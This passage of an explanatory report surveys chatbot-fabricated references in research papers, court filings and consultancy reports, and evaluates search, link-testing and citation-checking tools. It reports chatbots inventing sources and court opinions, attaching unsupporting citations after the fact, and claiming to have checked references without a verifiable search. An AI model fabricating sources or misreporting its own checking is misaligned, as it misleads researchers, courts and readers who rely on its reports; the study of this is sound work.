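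Topaz and colleagues excluded about 115,000 references per 10,000 papers, which could account for the whole gap. If a little over 1% of those were fabricated, the team's total would equal Zhao's. That rate is quite plausible if invented references end up mostly in the excluded group, but nobody has checked that group by the same method.

The two studies also use different standards of proof. Topaz and colleagues compared each reference with the record for its identifier, filtered out harmless mismatches and searched four databases for the rest. Their system was right about 91% of the time when it called a reference fabricated, so around 360 of the 4,046 may be real works. Zhao's estimate includes any rise in the unmatched share since 2022, whatever the cause. The count in *The Lancet* is therefore better evidence that particular papers contain invented references, but a poor estimate of how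 many there are. The true number is probably far higher, though it could be below Zhao's estimate if authors' citing habits have changed.

Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews in medicine, told Retraction Watch that the letter lacked "considerable details about the methods". The researchers had validated the system on only 500 records.

### Checking by hand

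Xu and colleagues used their software to check 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at eight leading conferences in AI and computer security. Sixteen research assistants then spent about a month inspecting every reference the software flagged. They found at least one invalid reference in 604 papers (1.07%). Of those, 486 (0.86% of all papers) had at least one untraceable reference, and the rest had only corrupted references.

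Between 2020 and 2024, 0.76% to 0.98% of papers a year had an invalid reference, rising to 1.61% in 2025. That works out at roughly 0.05% of references, about an eighth of the excess rate on arXiv. A lower rate is unsurprising because these conferences reject most submissions and the assistants removed many false alarms.

Some of the errors were not invented. Sixteen papers cited "AugMix", a real 2020 paper on making image classifiers more robust, under the same wrong title. Xu and colleagues traced that title to the "cite" button on OpenReview, the website that hosts the paper, so an author could have copied it without using a chatbot. A 2022 security paper also cited a supposed 2021 conference paper called "Heimdallr" that could not be traced.

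#### Why reviewers miss them

Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers to learn why such references get through, and received 94 usable responses. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 23 did not check references thoroughly and 24 had never suspected a fake one. Among all respondents, 39 admitted to pasting ready-made BibTeX references without checking them. Of the 75 who used AI tools, 13 had cited AI-suggested papers without reading them.

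The 30 reviewers were not a random sample, since people chose whether to respond to an email or a social media post. Even with a random sample of that size, the share who don't check thoroughly could be anywhere from about 59% to 88%. Respondents may also have exaggerated how careful they are, which would make the true figures worse. Of the 94 respondents, 86 held authors primarily responsible for accurate citations, and reviewers who think this have little reason to check.

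### Are chatbots the cause?

In all four of Zhao's collections, the share of unmatched references was stable for years and rose after ChatGPT appeared, which suggests that chatbots are a cause. The collections supply their references in different formats, so a fault in reading one format could not explain all four increases. Papers whose abstracts use more words typical of chatbots also have more unmatched references.

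Across arXiv's subfields, the correlation between estimated chatbot use and the excess rate is 0.441, so chatbot use statistically accounts for about a fifth of its variation between subfields. The correlation could also arise if authors who are not fluent in English use chatbots to polish their abstracts and cite more journals that the databases don't index. The old error rate would not correct for this if such authors now write a larger share of papers.

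Fabricated references rose most steeply in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Topaz and colleagues attribute the delay in biomedicine to the 100 to 200 days between submission and publication. But 200 days from late 2022 is only mid-2023, so this explanation works only if most authors began using chatbots for references around the end of 2023. It also can't explain why fabricated references in preprints, which don't wait for a journal, rose most steeply at the same time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the later rise came from AI search tools and research assistants, but they have no data on which tools authors used. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, the share of affected papers did not rise until 2025, and they say that the timing does not establish causality.

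They nevertheless claim in their discussion that survey participants who used AI inserted invalid references at significantly higher rates. By their description, they asked participants about their habits but did not examine their references, so the survey can't support that claim.

Topaz and colleagues name two other possible contributors: more activity by paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, and changes in which journals the archive includes. They found signs of a mill in one surgical journal, where the same two authors appeared on 11 papers in 2025. The papers contained 15 fabricated references in total and covered subjects from gene editing to gut bacteria. Mills can also use chatbots, so evidence of a mill does not rule out chatbot use. If the archive added many weaker journals in 2024, the rate could have risen without any author behaving differently.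 But neither explanation easily accounts for the increase on arXiv, which is not a journal and where paper mills have less to gain.

Chatbots are therefore the most likely main cause of the overall rise, though they need not be behind any one reference.

### In court

In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. They made a worse mistake when the court and the opposing side questioned the decisions: they defended them and submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, fined the two of them and their firm $5,000, and ordered them to write to the judges named on the false opinions.

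This summary comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions compiled by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin. He includes cases in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, and a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database omits false citations that nobody noticed. Charlotin has also developed a reference checker, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but readers can look up the decisions themselves.

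The 17 May 2026 copy of the database listed 1,455 cases. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) recorded two earlier totals, and Vaquill AI, a legal software company, recorded a later one.

| Date | Cases listed | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
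| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

Charlotin's list is still growing, but no faster than in the first months of 2026. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports research by a legal scholar showing that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. The list can keep growing while new cases fall because Charlotin also adds older decisions as he learns of them. Such late additions will also raise the count for the most recent quarter, so the fall may turn out smaller than it now looks.

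eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the growth in 2025, since it should also have uncovered more cases from 2023 and 2024. That argument is weak. Judges and opposing lawyers check the filings in front of them and have little reason to reopen old ones, so greater vigilance would mostly add new cases.

The number of cases also includes errors other than fabricated citations. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites a LawDistrict analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. People representing themselves were responsible for 60% of the US cases. They may have no access to a legal database, which makes it harder for them than for a lawyer to check whether a cited case exists.

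### Consultancies and public bodies

In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government on the computer system that penalises welfare recipients. The report cited academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o.

GPTZero checked a 2026 KPMG report for fabricated references. GPTZero sells detection software and benefits from finding fabrications, so its verdicts need an independent check of whether each reference exists.

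In a case closer to economics research, Retraction Watch reported in late 2025 that a World Bank paper on obesity trends contained at least 14 fake references. No one has audited a representative sample of reports by consultancies or international organisations, so there is no fabrication rate to compare with those for journals. Although governments act on these reports, outside readers may scrutinise them less than journal articles.

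### Penalties

arXiv now has a one-year ban among its penalties. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes the repository's measures as initial sanctions for AI-related errors. A ban matters more to someone who posts often than to the newcomers who, on Zhao's evidence, cite most of the invented works, unless they too depend on arXiv to get noticed.

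Journals have mostly done nothing about papers already published. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remain uncorrected. For new submissions, Taylor & Francis says it returns papers with doubtful references to their authors and usually rejects them if the problem is more than minor. PLOS does not automatically treat a fabricated reference as misconduct, because misconduct requires intent, which the author's institution has to determine.

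Editors disagree about whether journals should retract papers with hallucinated references. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, want all such papers retracted, because authors are responsible for everything in their papers. David Resnik of the US National Institutes of Health would decide according to what the reference supports. Topaz agrees with Resnik and considers a correction more proportionate for one or two incidental references. If journals followed Bauchner and Rivara, they would retract all 2,810 papers that Topaz's team found, including any flagged by mistake. Resnik's approach requires someone to read each paper closely, which may be one reason so little has happened.

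Courts can act faster, but their penalties vary widely. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) found fines in about 19% of incidents. Most of the 51 US fines were below $5,000, but a few exceeded $20,000. Other courts have issued warnings, suspended lawyers or dismissed cases. One US state's court rules now require filings to include verification that the authorities cited exist and that the citations are accurate, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

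A recent Louisiana case shows why a rule that checks only whether cited sources exist would be too narrow. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes how a law clerk found false quotations in a draft that a lawyer had written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. In May 2026, the judge found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited rulings or misrepresented them. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice.

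## How far search and automatic checking reduce fabrication

A chatbot asked to correct its own citations, as in the Louisiana lawyer's case, cannot check them unless it can look them up. Web search lets it look them up while it writes, and separate programs can check the references afterwards. Both methods remove many fabricated citations, but they are much less reliable at catching real sources that do not support the claim.

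### Where errors enter when a model searches

A search-enabled model typically produces a sourced answer in five steps:

1. The model decides whether to search and, if so, writes a query.
2. A search engine returns a list of pages.
3. The software adds this list to the text the model is working from. It may also open some of the pages and add longer passages.
4. The model writes its answer.
5. The model attaches citations. In some systems it writes a number, which the software turns into a link to one of the search results. In others it writes out the address or the whole reference itself.

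A model that skips the search at step 1 answers from memory. If the search at step 2 finds nothing suitable, the model may fill the gap from memory. At step 4, it can mix details from several results, such as one paper's title and another's journal. It can also write a claim from memory and then cite a real page on the same subject that may not contain the claim. At step 5, a citation number may match none of the search results, and a written-out web address may never have existed.

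Software can prevent invented links by letting the model cite only pages it has opened. WebGPT, a research system that OpenAI built before ChatGPT, worked this way, and Rao and colleagues recommend the same for today's systems. This restriction would not stop a model from citing the wrong page for a claim.

### Answers without a search

In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined how often models with access to search answer without using it. They analysed 13,929 answers that 11 such models gave to users of LMArena, a website for comparing chatbots, in March and April 2025.

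| Model family | Answers | Answers with no page visit in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 2,394 | 34% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 5,272 | 24% |
| Sonar (Perplexity) | 6,263 | 2% |
| All | 13,929 | 15.6% |

Some of these answers needed no search, because people also use LMArena for creative writing and programming. The share could therefore be lower for requests that need a source.

The logs may also be incomplete, especially for GPT-4o. About 7% of its citations were to pages missing from its logs, so either OpenAI removes some pages from the logs or the model cited those pages from memory. If OpenAI logs only the pages that an answer cites, an answer based on several pages but citing none would look as if the model had not searched.

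Strauss and colleagues studied how often chatbots use websites without crediting them, so they left out any citation that did not match a page in the log and did not measure fabrication. In the 2025 economics rerun, at least a third of GPT-4o's references were not real, and skipped searches probably explain only some of these. Even if GPT-4o had skipped the search for 24% of the prompts and invented every reference in those answers, other answers would probably have contained false references too.

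Models that search can still get references wrong. In the BibTeX test by Rao and Callison-Burch, the three models used search for more than 97% of the papers published in 2025 and 2026, but got only 65.0% of the fields right for these papers, compared with 92.7% for famous older ones. Accuracy fell most for page numbers, from 93.2% to 41.4%. GPT-5 consulted a median of about 65 sources for the recent papers, against 30 for the famous ones, so a lack of searching does not explain the drop.

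### Invented links in search-enabled answers

Web links provide the best evidence on how often search-enabled models invent sources. Rao and colleagues checked the links in ten systems' answers to 100 research questions in English and Chinese. They classed a dead link as hallucinated if the Wayback Machine had no copy of it, and as stale if it did. Between 3.0% and 13.3% of each system's links were hallucinated. For the two deep research agents combined, the rate was 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight other search-enabled models.

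These averages don't show that deep research agents are worse in general, because Google's agent supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links. The two companies' results point in opposite directions:

| Developer | Deep research agent | Models with ordinary search |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 13.3% | 4.6% and 4.8% |
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 5.4% to 8.8% |

OpenAI's agent did better than all four of the company's ordinary search models in the test. But long reports contain more links that could be invented. Google's agent averaged 113 links per report, about 15 of them hallucinated. OpenAI's averaged 41, with one or two hallucinated. Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary search averaged 16 links per answer, with fewer than one hallucinated.

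Rao and colleagues compared 32 fields using questions written by experts. In economics, 6.2% of links were dead, close to the lowest rate of 5.4%, in business. The economics rate was 7.4% for GPT-5.1, 6.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The low rate for economics is weak evidence about how often chatbots invent economics sources, because the figures include stale links and the researchers took the addresses from the search tools' records, not from the text of the answers. The rate mainly shows that search engines return few dead pages for economics questions.

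#### Are these rates lower bounds?

Gaps in the archive inflate the hallucination rates that Rao and colleagues call lower bounds. A link counts as stale only if the archive has a copy, so gaps can't make hallucinated links look stale, although the researchers say in places that they can.

The size of the error depends on how complete the archive is. Let *a* be the share of dead but once real pages that it holds. The stale links are then a share *a* of all the links to such pages, and the rest have been counted as hallucinated. Removing them gives

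invented links = hallucinated links − stale links × (1 − *a*)/*a*

Nobody knows *a* for these links, so the next table uses 80% as an example. The last column gives the value of *a* at which missing copies alone would explain every link classed as hallucinated.

| System | Hallucinated | Stale | Invented if *a* is 80% | *a* at which none are invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 3.0% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 62% |
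| OpenAI deep research | 3.5% | 6.6% | 1.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 4.8% | 1.1% | 4.5% | 19% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 13.3% | 5.2% | 12.0% | 28% |

The 13.3% rate for Google's agent hardly changes, because missing pages could explain it only if the archive lacked most dead pages. The rates of about 3% are much less reliable and could easily be twice the true figure.

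Connection failures may also inflate the rates. In the main count, the researchers counted a link as dead if the connection failed, but when they opened 65 such links in a full browser, 34 led to working sites.

Other errors lower the measured rates. Some websites redirect unknown addresses to their home page, so an invented link can appear to work. An invented address can also match a real but unrelated page. Because the errors go in both directions, the rates are estimates, not lower bounds.

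### Letting the model test its own links

Rao and colleagues also wrote urlhealth, a short open-source program that requests a page and classifies its link as live, dead with an archived copy, probably hallucinated, or unknown. "Unknown" covers sites that block automated visits or return an unclear error. They gave the program to three search-enabled models, which could test their links and replace bad ones before finishing an answer. Each model answered 435 of the expert questions.

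The researchers report that dead links fell to under 1% for all three models. However, their breakdown of the links by status gives different figures:

| Model | Before | After, as reported | After, from the breakdown | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 10.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 19.7% |

The discrepancy matters most for GPT-5.1. Its rate of dead links fell by a factor of 26 if the final rate was 0.6%, but only by a factor of about seven, and not below 1%, if it was 2.4%. The breakdown may include links that a model proposed and later dropped, which would explain the higher figures for GPT-5.1 and Gemini but not the lower one for Claude.

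These figures exclude the unknown links, some of which are dead. The researchers opened 600 unknown links from their main experiment in a full browser and found that 11% were dead. If 11% of the unknown links here were also dead, the true rate would be above 1% for all three models, but the improvement would still be large.

Urlhealth helps only if the model acts on the results. In an earlier trial, GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged. After up to 14 rounds of correction, 48 hallucinated links remained, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers did not work.

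Urlhealth also passes an invented article if its link opens a real page, because the program does not compare the page with the reference.

### Copying the reference from a database

Rao and Callison-Burch try to avoid errors in references by fetching records from publishers and databases, so that no language model has to generate the volume or page numbers. Their program, clibib, takes a DOI or another identifier and retrieves the matching record through software from Zotero, a free reference manager.

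The researchers tested two ways of using clibib. In the one-stage version, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for the paper, sent its identifier to clibib and wrote the reference. In the two-stage version, each model first wrote a reference using ordinary search. The researchers' program then fetched the database record, and the model used it to correct the reference. Gemini 3 Flash took part only in the two-stage test.

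| | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Fields correct, before and after | 80.9% → 85.3% | 83.6% → 91.5% |
| References correct in every field, before and after | about 50% → 70% | 50.9% → 78.3% |
| Correct fields that became wrong | 4.8% | 0.8% |

Part of the advantage of two stages probably comes from separating the search from the correction, as Rao and Callison-Burch conclude. But the two-stage version also had an easier task, because its program looked up each paper by the address or DOI stored in the benchmark, while the models in the one-stage version had to find the identifier themselves. The one-stage result is the better guide to everyday use, since chatbot users don't have the right DOI stored in advance.

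Both results may be somewhat too favourable, because the researchers also used clibib to build the answer key. An entry that copies an error from a database record could count as correct.

The test measures how well clibib repairs references to real papers. In the one-stage version, it corrected 49.2% of missing fields but only 18.1% of fabricated values. When clibib found no record, the model kept the reference it had already written. This was sensible in the test because every paper existed. When a user asks an open question, however, the same rule would leave invented references in the answer, so a failed lookup should trigger a warning instead.

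### Checking a finished reference list

Editors and readers usually receive a reference list after the chatbot has written it. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for such lists that combines several AI agents. One agent extracts the details of each reference from the PDF. Another looks for a close match among references that the system has already verified. If there is none, a third searches the web, and a language model compares the results with the reference's title, authors, venue and identifier. If the reference fails this comparison, the system checks it again against Google Scholar, publishers' pages and other scholarly sources.

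CiteAudit compares more details than CiteVerifier, which compares only titles. CiteAudit labels a reference "fake" if any detail it compares is inconsistent with the record, apart from small differences such as those between a preprint and its published version. Its "fake" references therefore include corrupted citations.

Shi and colleagues tested the system on two sets of references. One set consists of clean bibliographic records, some of which they altered, for example by changing a word in the title or adding an author. The other is a real-world set of 2,889 genuine references and 467 with errors that they found in manuscripts and scholarly records.

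| Checker | Fakes caught, edited set | Genuine references flagged, edited set | Fakes caught, real-world set | Genuine references flagged, real-world set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |

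GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 genuine references in the edited set but nearly half of the genuine references in the real-world set. Shi and colleagues argue that the edited set is realistic because GPTZero caught the same share of fakes in both sets. That is evidence that the fakes are realistic, but not that the genuine references are, since GPTZero wrongly flagged those almost three times as often in the real-world set. The results on real manuscripts are therefore a better guide for choosing a checker.

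As with CiteVerifier, false alarms make up a larger share of flags when fewer references are fake. In the real-world set, where 14% of references were fake, 74.9% of those CiteAudit flagged were fake. If only 1% were fake, about five out of six flagged references would be genuine. An author with 50 genuine references would have to look into two or three false alarms on average. That is manageable, but an editor should not reject a paper because of a flag alone. As with confidence thresholds for answering, how strict the checker should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

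Shi and colleagues also examined why the general chatbots did badly, and found that the chatbots did not reliably run a search the researchers could verify, even when told to look a reference up. A chatbot's statement that it has checked a reference is therefore weak evidence unless the chatbot shows the record it found.

#### Legal citations

Courts need a checker that also reads the cited decision. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, describe a Princeton test of such a checker. They assembled 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and inserted five types of error. Most excerpts came from federal appeals filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers commonly used chatbots. GPT-5 could search legal databases and the web repeatedly before answering.

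| Inserted error | Share caught | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% | An index of cases |
| The case name and the citation belong to different cases | 97.1% | An index of cases |
| The case does not support the legal point | 84.0% | The text of the decision |
| The quotation is not exact | 82.6% | The text of the decision |
| The page reference is wrong | 18.2% | The official page numbers |
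| All errors | 82.8% | |

Liu and colleagues attribute the 18.2% to limited access. Free public databases often leave out the official page numbers, and a better model would not solve this problem.

These figures show how many errors GPT-5 caught, but not how many correct citations it wrongly flagged. A checker that rejected everything would also catch 100% of nonexistent cases. Without a false-alarm rate, a court cannot estimate how much work the system would save. The system did also find more than ten mistakes that the original authors had missed, including a volume number of 216 that should have been 276.

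### Filters that need no database

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser's audit of ten models running without search, tests three simpler ways to separate real references from false ones. The simplest is to keep only references that several models give independently. In Naser's check, 16.5% of the titles that only one model cited matched a real work, compared with 87.4% of those that two models cited and 95.6% of those that three or more cited. The share for titles that exactly three models cited was 91.8%.

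Repeating a prompt to a single model works in a similar way. Naser gave each model the same prompt three times. References that appeared in at least two of the answers matched a real work 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for those that appeared only once. Both filters work for the same reason as the consistency checks described earlier.

Some of the agreement between models may come from the experiment's design. In one condition, the models chose papers from a supplied list, so they would often have picked the same ones, and almost all of those would exist. If the published rates include those answers, the filters would do worse on references recalled from memory than those rates suggest. Agreement is also weaker evidence that a paper exists when the models are closely related. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared far more titles than most pairs did, so a match between them should not count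 as independent confirmation.

#### Real works that the filters discard

A filter that keeps only repeated references also discards real ones. Suppose models name 800 titles once each and 200 titles at least three times. At Naser's rates, the consensus filter would keep 191 real works and discard 132, or about 41% of the real works. The actual loss depends on how many titles the models share, which Naser does not report. It is probably higher than an estimate based on the match rates, because many references that failed Naser's check were to real works.

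The discarded works are also likely to be the less famous ones. This hardly matters to someone who wants the standard papers on a subject, but an economist looking for the only two studies of a local tax may find that the filter has removed them. Papers that fail the filter should be looked up in a database before they are discarded.

#### Judging a reference by its appearance

Naser's third method is a small statistical program that classifies references from their text alone, using 27 features such as the number of authors, title length and year. False references had slightly fewer authors on average (1.81 against 2.07), had more recent dates and used "et al." far less often (5% against 22%).

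Given a random pair of references, one false and one real, the program ranked the false one as more suspicious 87.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. For models not included in its training data, the average was 83.4%, ranging from 67.2% for Kimi K2.5 to 91.6% for GPT-4o-mini. The program classified 79.1% of references correctly, compared with the 58.3% that would have been correct if every reference were labeled real.

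The features have little to do with whether a work exists. A recent paper by a single author looks suspicious to the program even if it is genuine, and such papers are common in economics, which was not among Naser's four fields. "Et al." may have been more common in the supplied lists of papers, in which case the program partly learned to recognise copied references. Naser proposes the program as a first filter before a database search. It could help users decide which references to check first, but references that look ordinary still need checking.

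### Real sources that do not support the claim

All of these tools except the legal checker mainly test whether a source exists and whether its details are right, so they don't help catch real sources that don't support the claims they are cited for.

Rao and colleagues checked for dead links in answers from DeepResearch Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Du and colleagues, who had already tested whether the cited pages supported the claims. According to Rao's summary, the pages supported the claims for 94% of citations from Claude with search, but only 78% of those from OpenAI's deep research agent. The agent's 22% rate of unsupported citations is about six times its 3.5% rate of hallucinated links, so checking only whether cited pages exist would miss the larger problem.

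Du and colleagues assumed that the links worked. If the 78% support rate applies only to links to existing pages, and 3.5% of the agent's links point to pages that never existed, then about 75% of its citations exist and support the claim.

In a 2023 study of four early AI search engines, Liu, Zhang and Liang found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. Those systems are now out of date, but newer ones still have citation problems. On DRACO, a 2026 benchmark based on real requests to Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The score comes from a marking scheme, so it does not mean that 35% of the citations were unsupported.

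In a test using SourceCheckup, a 2025 system by Wu and colleagues for checking medical citations, models without web access gave valid web addresses only 40% to 70% of the time, while models with retrieval invented none. But a valid address can still lead to a page that doesn't support the medical claim.

A model can cite a source that supports a claim without having taken the claim from that source. Rao and colleagues cite work by Wallat and colleagues, who found that up to 57% of citations in answers with retrieval were "post-rationalised", meaning that the model generated the claim from its training and then attached a document that seemed to match. Some of these citations will be correct, but the search did nothing to correct the claim, so if a figure is wrong, the citation only makes it look better supported.

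Programs can read sources too, if they have access. In a 2026 test by Li and colleagues, a system designed to find unsupported citations was almost perfect when it could open the cited paper, but its accuracy fell to between 66% and 80% when the paper was behind a paywall. Many economics articles are paywalled. A free working-paper version often helps, although its estimates may differ from the published ones.

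### How to check a sourced economic estimate

Software can do much of the first two steps below, but the others require someone to read the paper. The quickest steps come first, so a reader should need only a minute or two to catch an invented paper.

1. **Search for the title in Google Scholar or another bibliographic database.** If nothing comes up, look at the authors' own publication lists, because databases may not yet include a new working paper. This catches fabricated citations.
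2. **Compare the authors, year and journal with the database record, then open the DOI and read the title on the page.** This catches corrupted citations and DOIs that belong to another paper.
3. **Find the estimate in the paper's text or tables.** An extract in the search results isn't enough. This catches unsupported citations, including those where the chatbot remembered a figure and then found a paper to go with it.
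4. **Check what the estimate measures.** Look for the country, period and units, and whether the effect is short-run or long-run. This catches a real figure used for the wrong question, such as a gasoline elasticity from the 1970s given for the 2000s.
5. **Check whether the authors estimated the figure themselves.** If they took it from another paper, repeat the first four steps with that paper. This catches mistakes that the authors made when copying the figure.
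6. **Look for a later version, a correction or a retraction, and compare the estimate with those in a survey of the literature.** This catches figures that the authors have since revised, and accurately cited estimates that are far from what most other studies have found.
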